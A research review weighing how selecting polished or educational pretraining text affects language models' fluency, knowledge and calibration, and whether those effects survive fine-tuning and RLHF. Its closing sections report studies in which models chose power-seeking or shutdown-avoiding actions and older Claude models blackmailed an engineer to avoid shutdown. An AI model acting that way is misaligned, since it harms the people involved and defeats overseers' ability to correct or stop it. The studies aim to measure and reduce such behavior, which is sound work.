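Wettig and colleagues show that selecting data can have the same effect as RLHF. They sample documents with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is a document's quality rating and a lower τ makes the selection stricter. With a large enough sample, pretraining on the selected documents approximates pretraining on random ones and then using RLHF to make highly rated documents more likely. Here τ plays the role of β, which sets the strength of RLHF's KL penalty. In theory, a developer can therefore get the same style at either stage,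 but any danger in training a model towards prose that pleases raters should also apply to selecting pretraining text on the same basis.

Post-training also takes much less compute. Garrod and colleagues used their scorers at both stages. Scoring the corpus took about 2,300 GPU-hours before any pretraining began, while post-training needed 1,008 prompts and a single GPU. When they combined the scores with a reward for answer structure, a language model judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's.

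The most direct test of whether a style's share of the pretraining data matters comes from mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures that included worked solutions in recognizably different formats. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and the models quickly settled on one format. In one run, the pretrained model wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of another, TinyGSM, but within one pass through the training questions it was writing mostly in the TinyGSM format.

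Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The pretrained model used a similar mix of formats to before, but this time reinforcement learning shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than the model from the first run. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning, and in most of their runs the model settled on the most accurate format. Still, changing the share of one kind of text in pretraining changed the result of post-training, and a developer could not have predicted this from how often the pretrained model used each format.

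Reinforcement learning also has little to reward if the model almost never produces the desired behavior. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning failed to extend reasoning skills to contexts that were nearly absent from pretraining, but succeeded reliably once the model's exposure to them exceeded about 1%. If style works the same way, polished prose is common enough, since books alone made up about 6% of the corpus that Peng and colleagues rated. But polished prose that is careful about uncertainty, such as an essay that gives a probability for each of its main claims, might be too rare.

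Supervised fine-tuning is less limited because developers can supply examples in any style, such as the novels that Zierstek and colleagues used. It can also make a model more persuasive. But a careful historian's phrasing is probably easier to teach than the judgment behind it, which depends on knowledge that comes mostly from pretraining.

### Where the three positions disagree

Evidence could settle most of the dispute between people who worry about polished prose, people who think good writing carries knowledge, and people who think post-training matters more. These are the main questions:

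- Among human-written texts of the same length on the same subject, are the better-written ones more often true? Fact-checkers could test this on matched articles whose style other people had rated. If good writing carries knowledge, the answer should be yes even for opinion columns.
- When a developer increases the share of polished prose, does the model's knowledge improve as much as its writing? The worry predicts that writing will improve more. If post-training matters more, neither change should make much difference to the finished assistant.
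- Does a model pretrained on more persuasive writing become more confident than its accuracy justifies? A fair test would keep the facts in the text the same and change only how firmly the writers state them.
- After identical post-training, can people still distinguish models that saw different amounts of polished prose? They should not be able to if post-training chooses the style, unless one of the models saw almost none. The other two positions predict a lasting difference, either in overconfidence or in knowledge.
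- When a prompt or post-training makes a model's style more polished, do its factual claims change as well? If only the wording changes, developers can add polish late without much risk to accuracy. If the claims change too, the model has learned style and content together, and the choice of pretraining text matters more.
- Among a model's own answers to similar questions, are the better-written ones more often correct? If they are, readers who rely on style have some reason to. If they are not, good writing could mislead readers even if it is a fair sign of truth in books.

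## Does selecting polished text improve fluency more than knowledge?

Selecting polished text probably improves fluency more than knowledge in small models, but the gain in fluency is small. Models pretrained on text selected for its style predicted books slightly better than models trained on random text, and answered factual questions about equally well. Selecting text for its educational value improved knowledge more. All of these models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers measured fluency only indirectly, since none of them asked people to rate the models' writing.

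### Selecting for style in QuRating

The earliest close test is the one by Wettig and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 compare the style of about 250,000 pairs of excerpts. They then trained a smaller model to give each text its own rating, s, so that the ratings predicted the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_A − s_B))

The judge should prefer B 73% of the time if B's rating is 1 higher than A's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher.

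The judge agreed with the researchers on 98% of pairs that set a text such as a novel, a famous speech or a featured Wikipedia article against one such as a restaurant review, a spam message or a list. This shows that it could tell good writing from very bad writing, but not that it could tell an excellent essay from a competent one. The researchers also noticed that the word "beautiful" favored literary writing and "polished" favored academic writing, so a high rating could reflect either style.

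Each experiment trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens chosen from a corpus of 260 billion. A text's chance of selection was proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its rating for polish, rescaled so that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average selected text is about 0.5 standard deviations more polished than the corpus when τ is 2, and about 0.9 when τ is 1. Taking only the top-rated text raises the average by about 1.7 standard deviations. Each source's share of the text stayed fixed, so books made up about 6% of the training data every time. Selecting for polish therefore gave a model better-written books and web pages, but not more books.

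They also ran the selection in reverse, favoring the worst-written text. The table gives the results, with perplexity first (lower is better) and then two measures of correct answers:

| Text selected | Perplexity on all text | Perplexity on books | Natural Questions (%) | Average of ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst style only | 11.10 | 16.29 | 3.1 | 41.9 |
| Worse style favored (τ = 1) | 9.16 | 12.80 | 4.4 | 44.9 |
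| Worse style favored (τ = 2) | 8.96 | 12.27 | 4.7 | 45.1 |
| Random | 8.96 | 12.04 | 4.1 | 44.9 |
| Better style favored (τ = 2) | 8.90 | 11.70 | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| Better style favored (τ = 1) | 9.04 | 11.62 | 4.3 | 44.8 |
| Best style only | 10.53 | 12.03 | 2.5 | 43.4 |

A mild preference for polished text lowered perplexity on books from 12.04 to 11.70, which means the model gave the actual next token about 3% more probability on average. Training on 50% more randomly selected text lowered it to 11.34, so style selection achieved about half that gain without extra data. On the corpus as a whole, style selection achieved only about an eighth of the gain from extra data, so it mostly improved the model's predictions of books.

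Selecting mildly for style had no clear effect on knowledge. The paper's "world knowledge" score fell from 14.9 with random text to 14.1 with style-selected text, but that score averages two tests, and the whole decline came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options. Accuracy there fell from 25.7% to 23.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so neither model showed any knowledge on that test. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words, the style-selected model did slightly better than the model trained on random text, but so did the model trained on worse-written text.

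The ten-task average also varied little with style. It stayed between 44.8 and 45.1 whether the selection favored good writing or bad, and fell only when the researchers used only the top-rated or only the bottom-rated text. They attribute the harm from using only top-rated text to its covering too little of the range of ordinary text.

Selecting for educational value, by contrast, raised the average to 46.7, about what 50% more random data would have achieved, and improved scores on all ten tasks. Selecting for facts and trivia raised the average to 46.2. Both models had a perplexity of 8.91 on the whole corpus, almost the same as the 8.90 for the model trained on text selected for style, so a developer who watched only perplexity could not have told which selection improved task scores more.

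Wettig and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 conversations and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the model trained on random text. Only the educational-value model won clearly, with 57.3% of comparisons. If polished pretraining text made an assistant write noticeably better, the style-selected model should have had an advantage too. But a small model's answers can be bad in so many ways that slightly better prose might not affect GPT-4's judgment of overall quality.

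### What the selection rewards

Selecting documents this way has nearly the same effect as RLHF with the style rating as the reward, because pretraining teaches a model to match how often each kind of document appears in its training text. Selection multiplies each document's frequency by exp(s/τ), and ideal RLHF would multiply the model's probability of writing that document by the same factor.

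Suppose polished prose makes up 10% of a corpus and is rated 2 standard deviations above everything else. With τ = 2, selection makes it 2.7 times as common relative to the rest, which raises its share to 23%. An ideal model trained on the selected text would write polished prose 23% of the time if nothing in the prompt suggested a style.

The mathematics may also explain why the benchmark scores hardly moved. If a prompt already makes the style clear, all the likely continuations have similar ratings, so the factor exp(s/τ) cancels out and the ideal model continues as it would have without selection. Most of the benchmark questions came with worked examples that fixed the form of the answer, so the tests could easily miss a change in how the model writes when it has more freedom. Unlike the ideal model, a small real one gets better at predicting whatever kind of text is more common in its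 training data, which is presumably why perplexity on books improved.

The reward in ordinary RLHF depends on the user's request, whereas the style rating depends only on the document. A beautifully written answer to the wrong question would get the top rating, so nothing in the selection encourages a model to be right or relevant.

### Three tests of the same style ratings

*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger benefit. They trained a model of the same size on 30 billion tokens selected using Wettig's style ratings, and its average score over eight tasks rose from 43.78 to 45.83. Training on twice as much random text gave 45.70. Most of the improvement was in what they call general knowledge, which rose by 4.35 points.

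That label makes the two papers look more opposed on knowledge than they are. The general knowledge score averages three sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ), and Wettig and colleagues count the same three sets as reading comprehension. The individual tests still allow a direct comparison. A third team, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, used the same style ratings and the same tests on a model of that size trained on 20 billion tokens. These are the averages for the three science tests:

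| Experiment | Random text (%) | Style-selected text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues, mild preference | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| Wettig and colleagues, top-rated text only | 57.6 | 53.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, top-rated text only | 51.7 | 50.2 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 52.8 | 57.1 |

Zhuang and colleagues also appear to have kept only the top-rated text. If so, similar selections lowered the score by 4.4 points in one experiment and raised it by about the same amount in another. Xu and colleagues found a small loss on these tests, but their average over eight tasks was 47.5 with or without selection.

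Part of the explanation is that Zhuang and colleagues had a weaker model to improve on. Their model trained on random text scored almost 5 points lower than Wettig's, and style selection only raised it to about the level Wettig's reached without selection. Their peak learning rate was a tenth of Wettig's, and they updated the model half as often for the same amount of text. A model that learns slowly might gain more from cleaner data.

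They also selected from a rawer collection, whereas Wettig and colleagues started with a curated subset of it, which may have contained less bad text for the style ratings to remove. But Xu and colleagues also used the full collection and found no benefit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, selecting for style probably helped mostly by removing bad text, rather than by favoring beautiful prose. Selecting for cleanliness, a rating that rewards complete sentences and correct formatting and penalizes advertisements and stray links, helped almost as much. It raised the eight-task average by 1.90 points, compared with 2.05 for style and 2.11 for readability.

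Results from their main method support the same conclusion. They repeatedly assigned random weights to 25 ratings, selected text by the weighted total, and trained a tiny model on each selection. They then used the results to estimate which weights would let a model best predict held-out text. Educational value received the largest weight, 5.64%, and writing style the smallest, 0.05%, compared with 4% each if all the weights were equal. Selecting text by style alone was useful, but style seems to have added almost nothing once the other ratings were available.

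An average score can hide a loss in one skill. Selecting text for style made Zhuang's model better at science questions but worse at answering questions about a given passage. Its score on RACE, a reading comprehension test taken from school English exams, fell from 30% to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

### Novels, nonfiction and newspapers

Developers add books and journalism to their training data, and style ratings are an indirect way to study the effect. The National Library of Norway and two universities tested it more directly, because the government wanted to know what authors' work was worth to AI developers. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a corpus without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers. They then continued training nine copies of the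 model, each on a different selection of that material.

Overall scores fell by 1.40% with fiction and rose by 3.22% with nonfiction books and by 6.37% with newspapers. That looks like a clear ranking, with the most factual and heavily edited text doing best. The scores for individual skills are less tidy:

| Skill | Before | Fiction | Nonfiction books | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
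| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |

The overall score is the sum of the scores for these skills and three others. For each test, the researchers took the best result from several prompts and several numbers of examples, then added up measures as different as translation quality and the share of correct answers. Their warning about combining such different measures is justified because the whole gain from newspapers came from Norwegian language and translation. Without those two skills, newspapers would have lowered the total by 1.4% and fiction by 1.3%, while nonfiction books would have raised it by 0.6%.

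The separate scores, however, are more useful than the total for comparing fluency with knowledge. The Norwegian language tests cover comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, which all matter to editors. Nonfiction books raised the Norwegian language score by 14 points and newspapers raised it by 20, but neither changed the world knowledge score by more than half a point. The model trained on fiction produced the most varied text of any selection, but its world knowledge score fell slightly. All three kinds of edited writing improved some aspect of the model's language more than its knowledge.

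The language gains could have come partly from training on more Norwegian, because the original corpus also contained other Nordic languages, English and computer code. But the novels were in Norwegian too, and they raised the language score by only 3 points. The measure of variation and readability is also crude. It gives higher scores to texts with less repetition and factors in sentence length and long words, so a model could score well and still write badly.

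The researchers also did not give a copy of the model the same amount of extra training on its original corpus. All nine selections lowered the scores for reading comprehension and summarization, so some of the changes probably came from the extra training. Comparing fiction with nonfiction books avoids most of this problem because the training was equally long for both. But the fiction collection was smaller, so each novel appeared in training more than twice as often as each nonfiction book.

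The paper combines truthfulness and fairness, meaning freedom from social bias, in a single score. That score rose by 3.0 points with nonfiction books and fell by 5.5 with either fiction or newspapers. The drop with fiction fits the worry that polished prose makes models less accurate. But the drop was the same with newspapers, which are supposed to be factual, so the fairness questions may account for much of the change. Without a separate score for truthfulness, the paper's most relevant result can't be interpreted.

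Fiction did seem to teach common sense. It raised commonsense reasoning scores by 1.5 points, and books translated into Norwegian raised them by 3.5. English-language experiments show the same pattern. When Wettig and colleagues selected text whose words and word pairs resembled those in books, commonsense scores rose by 1.6 points even though the ten-task average fell. Zhuang and colleagues made a similar selection and saw a rise of 3.0. These tests include questions such as which ending best fits an everyday scene, and novels contain many such scenes. The pattern also fits Roland and So's conclusion that novels help a model invent plausible people. Made-up stories can teach a model how people usually behave, but not facts such as the year a treaty was signed.

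### After instruction tuning

De la Rosa and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their models on nearly 5,000 instructions with written answers. One of these models had been pretrained without the copyrighted material, and another with all of it plus more web text. Before fine-tuning, the model with the extra material led by 9.4 points on Norwegian language and 2.3 on world knowledge. After fine-tuning, its lead shrank to 2.9 points on language but grew slightly on world knowledge, to 3.1.

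A modest number of fine-tuning examples replaced most of the advantage in language but none of the advantage in knowledge, as the case for post-training predicts. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and one of the three categories of instruction was words and expressions, so the fine-tuning taught some of the skills that the language tests measured. But developers can also choose to teach those skills. If the result holds more widely, the lasting benefit of adding books and journalism is more likely to come from their content than from the quality of their writing.

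The extra material also mattered much less when the researchers started from an existing model, Mistral 7B, instead of training from scratch. The lead in overall score then fell from 6.7% to 0.6%. The researchers suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that adding more made little difference, or that its undisclosed training data included similar books and newspapers. Either explanation would also apply to a large commercial model.

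### Separating style from length and content

None of these experiments tested long-form writing as such. The judge in QuRating processed at most 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) at a time. The rating model scored longer texts in pieces and averaged the results, so a high rating indicates good sentences and paragraphs but can't show that an essay develops an argument well over several pages. The language models themselves handled at most 1,024 tokens at once, or 2,048 for the Norwegian models, so even those trained on whole books processed them only in short stretches.

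Selecting for style also changed the mix of topics. When Wettig and colleagues used a mild preference for style to choose 10% of a collection of web pages, they kept 14% of the pages about art and galleries but only 7% of those about cars. When they took only the top-rated pages, they kept 31% of the art pages. A model trained on such a selection might do worse on questions about engines because it was trained on fewer pages about them, regardless of how well the pages were written.

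"Good writing" can also mean clear organization, and the evidence for selecting on that is more favorable. Garrod and colleagues trained small models on the educational pages that passed their filter for accuracy, engagement and structure. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 38.1% to 39.0%. In another run, they accidentally used a stricter threshold for structure and looser ones for accuracy and engagement, and the average rose to 39.6%. They ran each selection only once, so the difference between the two could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that models learn more from text that introduces things in a sensible order. Most of the improvement was in science questions and choosing plausible endings, and broad academic knowledge barely improved.

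A better way to isolate style would be to write plain and polished versions of the same documents, check that both make the same claims at the same length, and train a model on each. If the two models differed only in how well they wrote, style and knowledge would be separable in pretraining. If the model trained on polished text also gave better answers, some of the benefit of good writing would have to come from how it presents information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz produced Wikipedia-style rewrites, which shows that creating the text is feasible, but they did not train models on the results.

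None of these researchers measured whether a model changed anyone's opinion, so persuasion would need a further test. In the main comparisons, their English-language models trained on 20 to 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, and were probably too weak to hold a convincing conversation.

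## Does the choice of pretraining text affect calibration, and does the effect last?

The choice of pretraining text can change how well a small model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the changes measured so far have no consistent direction. Post-training has a clearer effect. Reinforcement learning tends to make models overconfident unless it also rewards calibration. Some effects of pretraining text survive post-training, but the best evidence comes from tests of whether models choose harmful actions, which don't measure calibration.

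### Confidence after educational filtering

In theory, pretraining leaves a model calibrated on questions that resemble its training text, so a filter that removes some kinds of text could harm calibration on questions that resemble what was removed. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) compared nine mixtures of web text, computer code and reference material, using models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. Web text made up 25%, 45% or 65% of each mixture. It came from RefinedWeb, which has had little quality filtering, from DCLM, which a model has filtered for general quality, or from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with high educational value.

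The researchers tested every model on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after fine-tuning it on a standard set of instructions and answers. A model's confidence on a benchmark is the average probability it gives to the answers it picks. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into four categories and calculated the correlation between accuracy and confidence across the benchmarks in each category. A high correlation means the model is more confident on the benchmarks where it gets more answers right.

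The table shows what changed, before fine-tuning, when FineWeb-Edu took the place of RefinedWeb. The accuracy figures are in percentage points:

| Kind of question | Accuracy, 240M | Correlation, 240M | Accuracy, 1B | Correlation, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| Science | +2.1 | −0.14 | +2.5 | −0.03 |
| Whether one text implies another | +5.0 | −0.80 | −4.4 | +0.16 |
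| Meaning of words and sentences | +1.0 | +0.13 | −1.3 | −0.06 |

On science questions, educational filtering raised accuracy at both sizes and slightly weakened the correlation. The only large effect was on inference questions, which ask whether one text implies another. The small model became more accurate on these while its correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.12, which looks like the trade-off that people worried about polished prose would expect. In the larger model, accuracy fell and the correlation rose.

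The mixtures also differed in their source of computer code, but this is unlikely to explain the drop. The DCLM mixtures used the same code as the FineWeb-Edu ones, and the small models trained on the DCLM mixtures still had a correlation of 0.54 on inference questions.

### Why the correlation is not calibration error

This correlation can be perfect in a badly calibrated model. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on four benchmarks, with average confidences of 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The correlation is 1, yet the model is overconfident by 25 points on every benchmark. Another model scores 50%, 51%, 52% and 53%, with average confidences of 53%, 52%, 51% and 50%. Its correlation is −1, although its average confidence is always within 3 points of its score.

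Fan and colleagues' correlation shows only whether a model is more confident on the benchmarks where it scores higher. They interpret a negative correlation as a sign that the model is more confident when it is wrong, but their measure can't show this because it averages confidence over right and wrong answers together.

The inference category is also weak evidence for a large claim. It has only four benchmarks, and one has just 56 questions, so chance alone could easily move its accuracy by 6 or 7 points. Changing the share of code, with smaller shares of web text to make room for it, had equally large effects. In the larger model, the correlation on inference questions was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and +0.26 with 45%. A swing of 0.90 with no obvious pattern suggests that much of the 0.80 drop could be noise.

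Educational text is a poor proxy for polished prose. An educational filter would accept even a very plainly written page explaining photosynthesis to schoolchildren, and it might reject a brilliant polemic. In the CuraWeb ratings, writing quality and educational value were only weakly related. Comparing FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb therefore hardly tests whether models learn overconfidence from writers who argue a case and leave out their doubts. The comparison does show that a developer can improve a model's accuracy on a subject without improving its calibration.

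### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues also measured whether differences in confidence persisted after supervised fine-tuning. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine models' average confidence before fine-tuning with their average confidence afterwards. The mean correlation over the 20 benchmarks was 0.66 for the 240-million-parameter models and 0.41 for the larger ones. As a rough estimate from squaring these correlations, the pretraining mixture could account for about 44% of the variation in final confidence among the small models and 17% among the larger ones.

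For accuracy, the mean correlation instead rose from 0.49 in the small models to 0.59 in the larger ones. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if both trends continued, the choice of pretraining text would have a lasting effect on what a large assistant gets right and little effect on how confident it is. The paper also lists twice as many fine-tuning steps for the larger models, at half the learning rate, so size may not be the only reason their confidence changed more.

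The correlations behind these averages vary widely. In the larger models, the correlation was 0.88 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, and −0.35 on a test of social common sense. With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and most of the correlations for the larger models were below that.

Persistent confidence also isn't necessarily overconfidence. A mixture with more science could make a model both more accurate and more confident on science questions, and fine-tuning might preserve both. It is therefore more relevant whether the match between confidence and accuracy persisted. For common sense questions, the nine models' match before fine-tuning and their match afterwards had a correlation of 0.73 at the smaller size and 0.54 at the larger. For science questions, the correlation was 0.62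 at the smaller size and 0.31 at the larger. For inference questions, it was about −0.4 at both sizes, so mixtures that gave a better match before fine-tuning tended to give a worse one afterwards.

Fine-tuning can change the effect of educational filtering unpredictably. In the small models, the 0.80 gap on inference questions shrank to 0.12 after fine-tuning. In the larger models, there was almost no gap on questions about meaning before fine-tuning, but one appeared afterward, with a correlation of −0.44 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.11 for RefinedWeb. Fan and colleagues recommend choosing pretraining data with calibration in mind because fine-tuning can't easily overwrite its effects. Their results support that advice better for small models than for large ones, and a developer who tested mixtures only before fine-tuning could easily pick the wrong one.

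### Where stated confidence comes from

All of these figures concern probabilities that a model computes, but the worry about prose is more about the confidence a model states in words. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace this stated confidence back to the training text with a method they call TracVC.

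The researchers asked a model a question, then asked for the probability that its answer was correct. They used a keyword search to find the ten training documents most similar to the question and answer, and the ten most similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the first set would be about the prison, and the second would contain words such as "confidence" and "probability".

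They then estimated how much each document had influenced the stated confidence. A gradient gives the direction in which training on a text would adjust the model's numbers to make that text more likely. If the gradient for a document points the same way as the gradient for the model's statement of confidence, training on the document probably made the statement more likely. The estimate is the cosine of the angle between them:

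influence = (g_document · g_statement) / (|g_document| × |g_statement|)

Comparing each of the ten content documents with each of the ten confidence documents gives 100 pairs per question. The final score is a ratio:

ratio = pairs in which the content document had more influence / pairs in which the confidence document did

On pretraining text, documents about the subject won 43% of the comparisons in OLMo2-13B (a ratio of 0.75) and 53% in OLMo2-7B (a ratio of 1.12). Both are earlier models in the same family as Olmo 3. An older model with 7 billion parameters had a ratio of 1.11. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may be imitating the language of certainty instead of drawing on what it learned about the subject. They propose that larger models might be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but they tested only one model with 13 billion parameters.

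Post-training usually left the ratio on the same side of 1, and the researchers take this as a sign that pretraining decides which kind of text matters more. This is only indirect evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on expressed confidence, because the comparison used only documents from the post-training data.

Gradient-based estimates of influence are also fragile. They take less compute than retraining the model without a document, but they sometimes predict the results of retraining badly. For OLMo2-13B, the result even depends on how the estimates are summarized. The content documents had the higher average influence but the lower influence in most individual comparisons.

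The researchers repeated the calculation without the model's statement of confidence, and the ratios for pretraining text barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74 and from 1.12 to 1.15. They conclude that the method is robust to changes in that statement. But the result may be another reason for doubt, because the estimate may depend mostly on the question and the request for a probability.

Even with perfect estimates, the study would not show that polished prose harms calibration. A search for text resembling a request for a probability is more likely to find statistics lessons and survey forms than magazine essays. The study also didn't test whether models with a lower ratio were more overconfident. Its results make it plausible that a model can learn to express confidence separately from learning the facts, but they don't show whose writing it learned this from.

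### How reinforcement learning changes calibration

The best-known early evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the report for the finding that RLHF can make a model miscalibrated by concentrating its probability on too few answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that this can happen even when accuracy improves.

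In an invented example, a pretrained model gives one answer to each question a probability of 60% and another 40%. The first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples its answers, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives the model one point for each correct answer, and that nothing in the questions indicates which of the two answers is right. The likelier answer earns 0.2 points more on average. With a penalty of β = 0.1 for moving away from the pretrained model, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. The model's accuracy rises from 52% to 58%, but the answer it gives a probability of 92% is still right only 60% of the time. Pretraining would have discouraged this change, because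 it raises the average prediction loss from 0.67 to 1.05.

Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated. The third version was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using direct preference optimization (DPO), and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. Across more than 650 tests of various models, the post-trained ones were typically overconfident.

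There were exceptions. Post-trained models were underconfident when they reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but enough of their 50 attempts gave other answers to keep the measured confidence low.

Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. As in pretraining, a model trained on confident essays could learn probabilities that match the text of the essays but are overconfident about the world.

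Post-training can also make confidence depend on things unrelated to the evidence. *Mapping from Meaning* compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and found that rewording a question affected the chat version more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a finding that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. The paper also attributes the problem partly to scoring, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model selected for its scores should always guess.

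If the reward causes the problem, a different reward should reduce it, and recent experiments suggest that it does. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and well-calibrated statements of confidence before and after the reasoning. It reports the best trade-off among the methods compared for the smaller model, and one of the lowest calibration errors for the larger one. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token probabilities as the reward. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy, and substantially improved accuracy where a model was badly calibrated to begin with.

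These methods work when a computer can check the answer, or at least when the answer is short. An essay about whether a minimum wage destroys jobs contains dozens of claims, and some have no agreed answer to compare with the model's confidence. Developers are therefore more likely to fix calibration on short questions than in the long prose where a persuasive style matters most.

Post-training can damage or repair calibration, so an assistant's overconfidence is weak evidence about its pretraining text. To attribute the overconfidence to books, a developer would have to compare models with different pretraining text and identical post-training.

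### Pretraining effects that last

Pretraining could still matter after post-training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the outcome of post-training depends strongly on what the pretrained model already tends to produce.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of comparison needed to test calibration, but they measured a different behavior. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, about 1% of the text was artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted well. The researchers then gave the models similar situations and had them choose between a good action and a harmful one that would help the AI gain power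 or avoid shutdown.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the other model still chose it 9% of the time.

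This is good evidence that a small share of pretraining text can affect an assistant's behavior after post-training, but it doesn't show that a small share of confident essays would affect calibration. The added documents described exactly the behavior that the tests measured, averaging about 2,800 per question in the main set. A magazine essay has no such direct connection to how an AI assistant should state its confidence. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is now common.

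They also trained a model with added documents about AI systems behaving badly, which raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% before post-training. But after post-training, this model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. If overconfidence works the same way, a corpus full of dogmatic essays might make an assistant's overconfidence easier to correct, though nobody has tested this.

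The timing of the text mattered as well. When the researchers added good examples throughout pretraining, the finished assistant made harmful choices 13.2% of the time without the special instruction. When they added a tenth as many examples, all in the last 1% of training, the figure was 15.2%. Developers often save their higher-quality text for late in training, as this team did. If that text includes a lot of polished prose, it could influence the model much more than its share of the corpus suggests.

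### Training on stories and explanations

Anthropic has found similar effects in models close to its commercial ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They further trained pretrained models on artificial documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how the company wants Claude to behave, mixed with stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

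The stories were clearly fictional, which makes this result more relevant to polished prose. A novel could change how a model behaves by showing how a character thinks and speaks, even if it doesn't make the model believe false facts. Kutasov and colleagues think the stories work partly because the narration gives reasons for the characters' decisions. A narrator who weighs evidence and admits doubt might teach a model to do the same, and one who is always certain might have the opposite effect. These experiments did not measure calibration, however.

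The researchers also tested whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning. They gave four versions of a small Claude model the same training in avoiding harm, and the versions that had trained on the documents stayed ahead. But that training pushed in the same direction as the documents. If raters prefer confident answers, RLHF will work against any calibration a model learned from careful writers, and the effect might not last.

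Fine-tuning on the right behavior was less reliable when the examples were narrow. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers improved the responses so that the assistant explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on a broader audit. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

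By December 2026, Anthropic was less optimistic about how far such training carries over. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because a method can carry over from stories to a blackmail test and still fail in many other situations.

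Kutasov and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures that could apply to calibration. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when a situation is unlike anything in its later training. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, presumably because the scenario then seemed more like an ordinary story about an AI.

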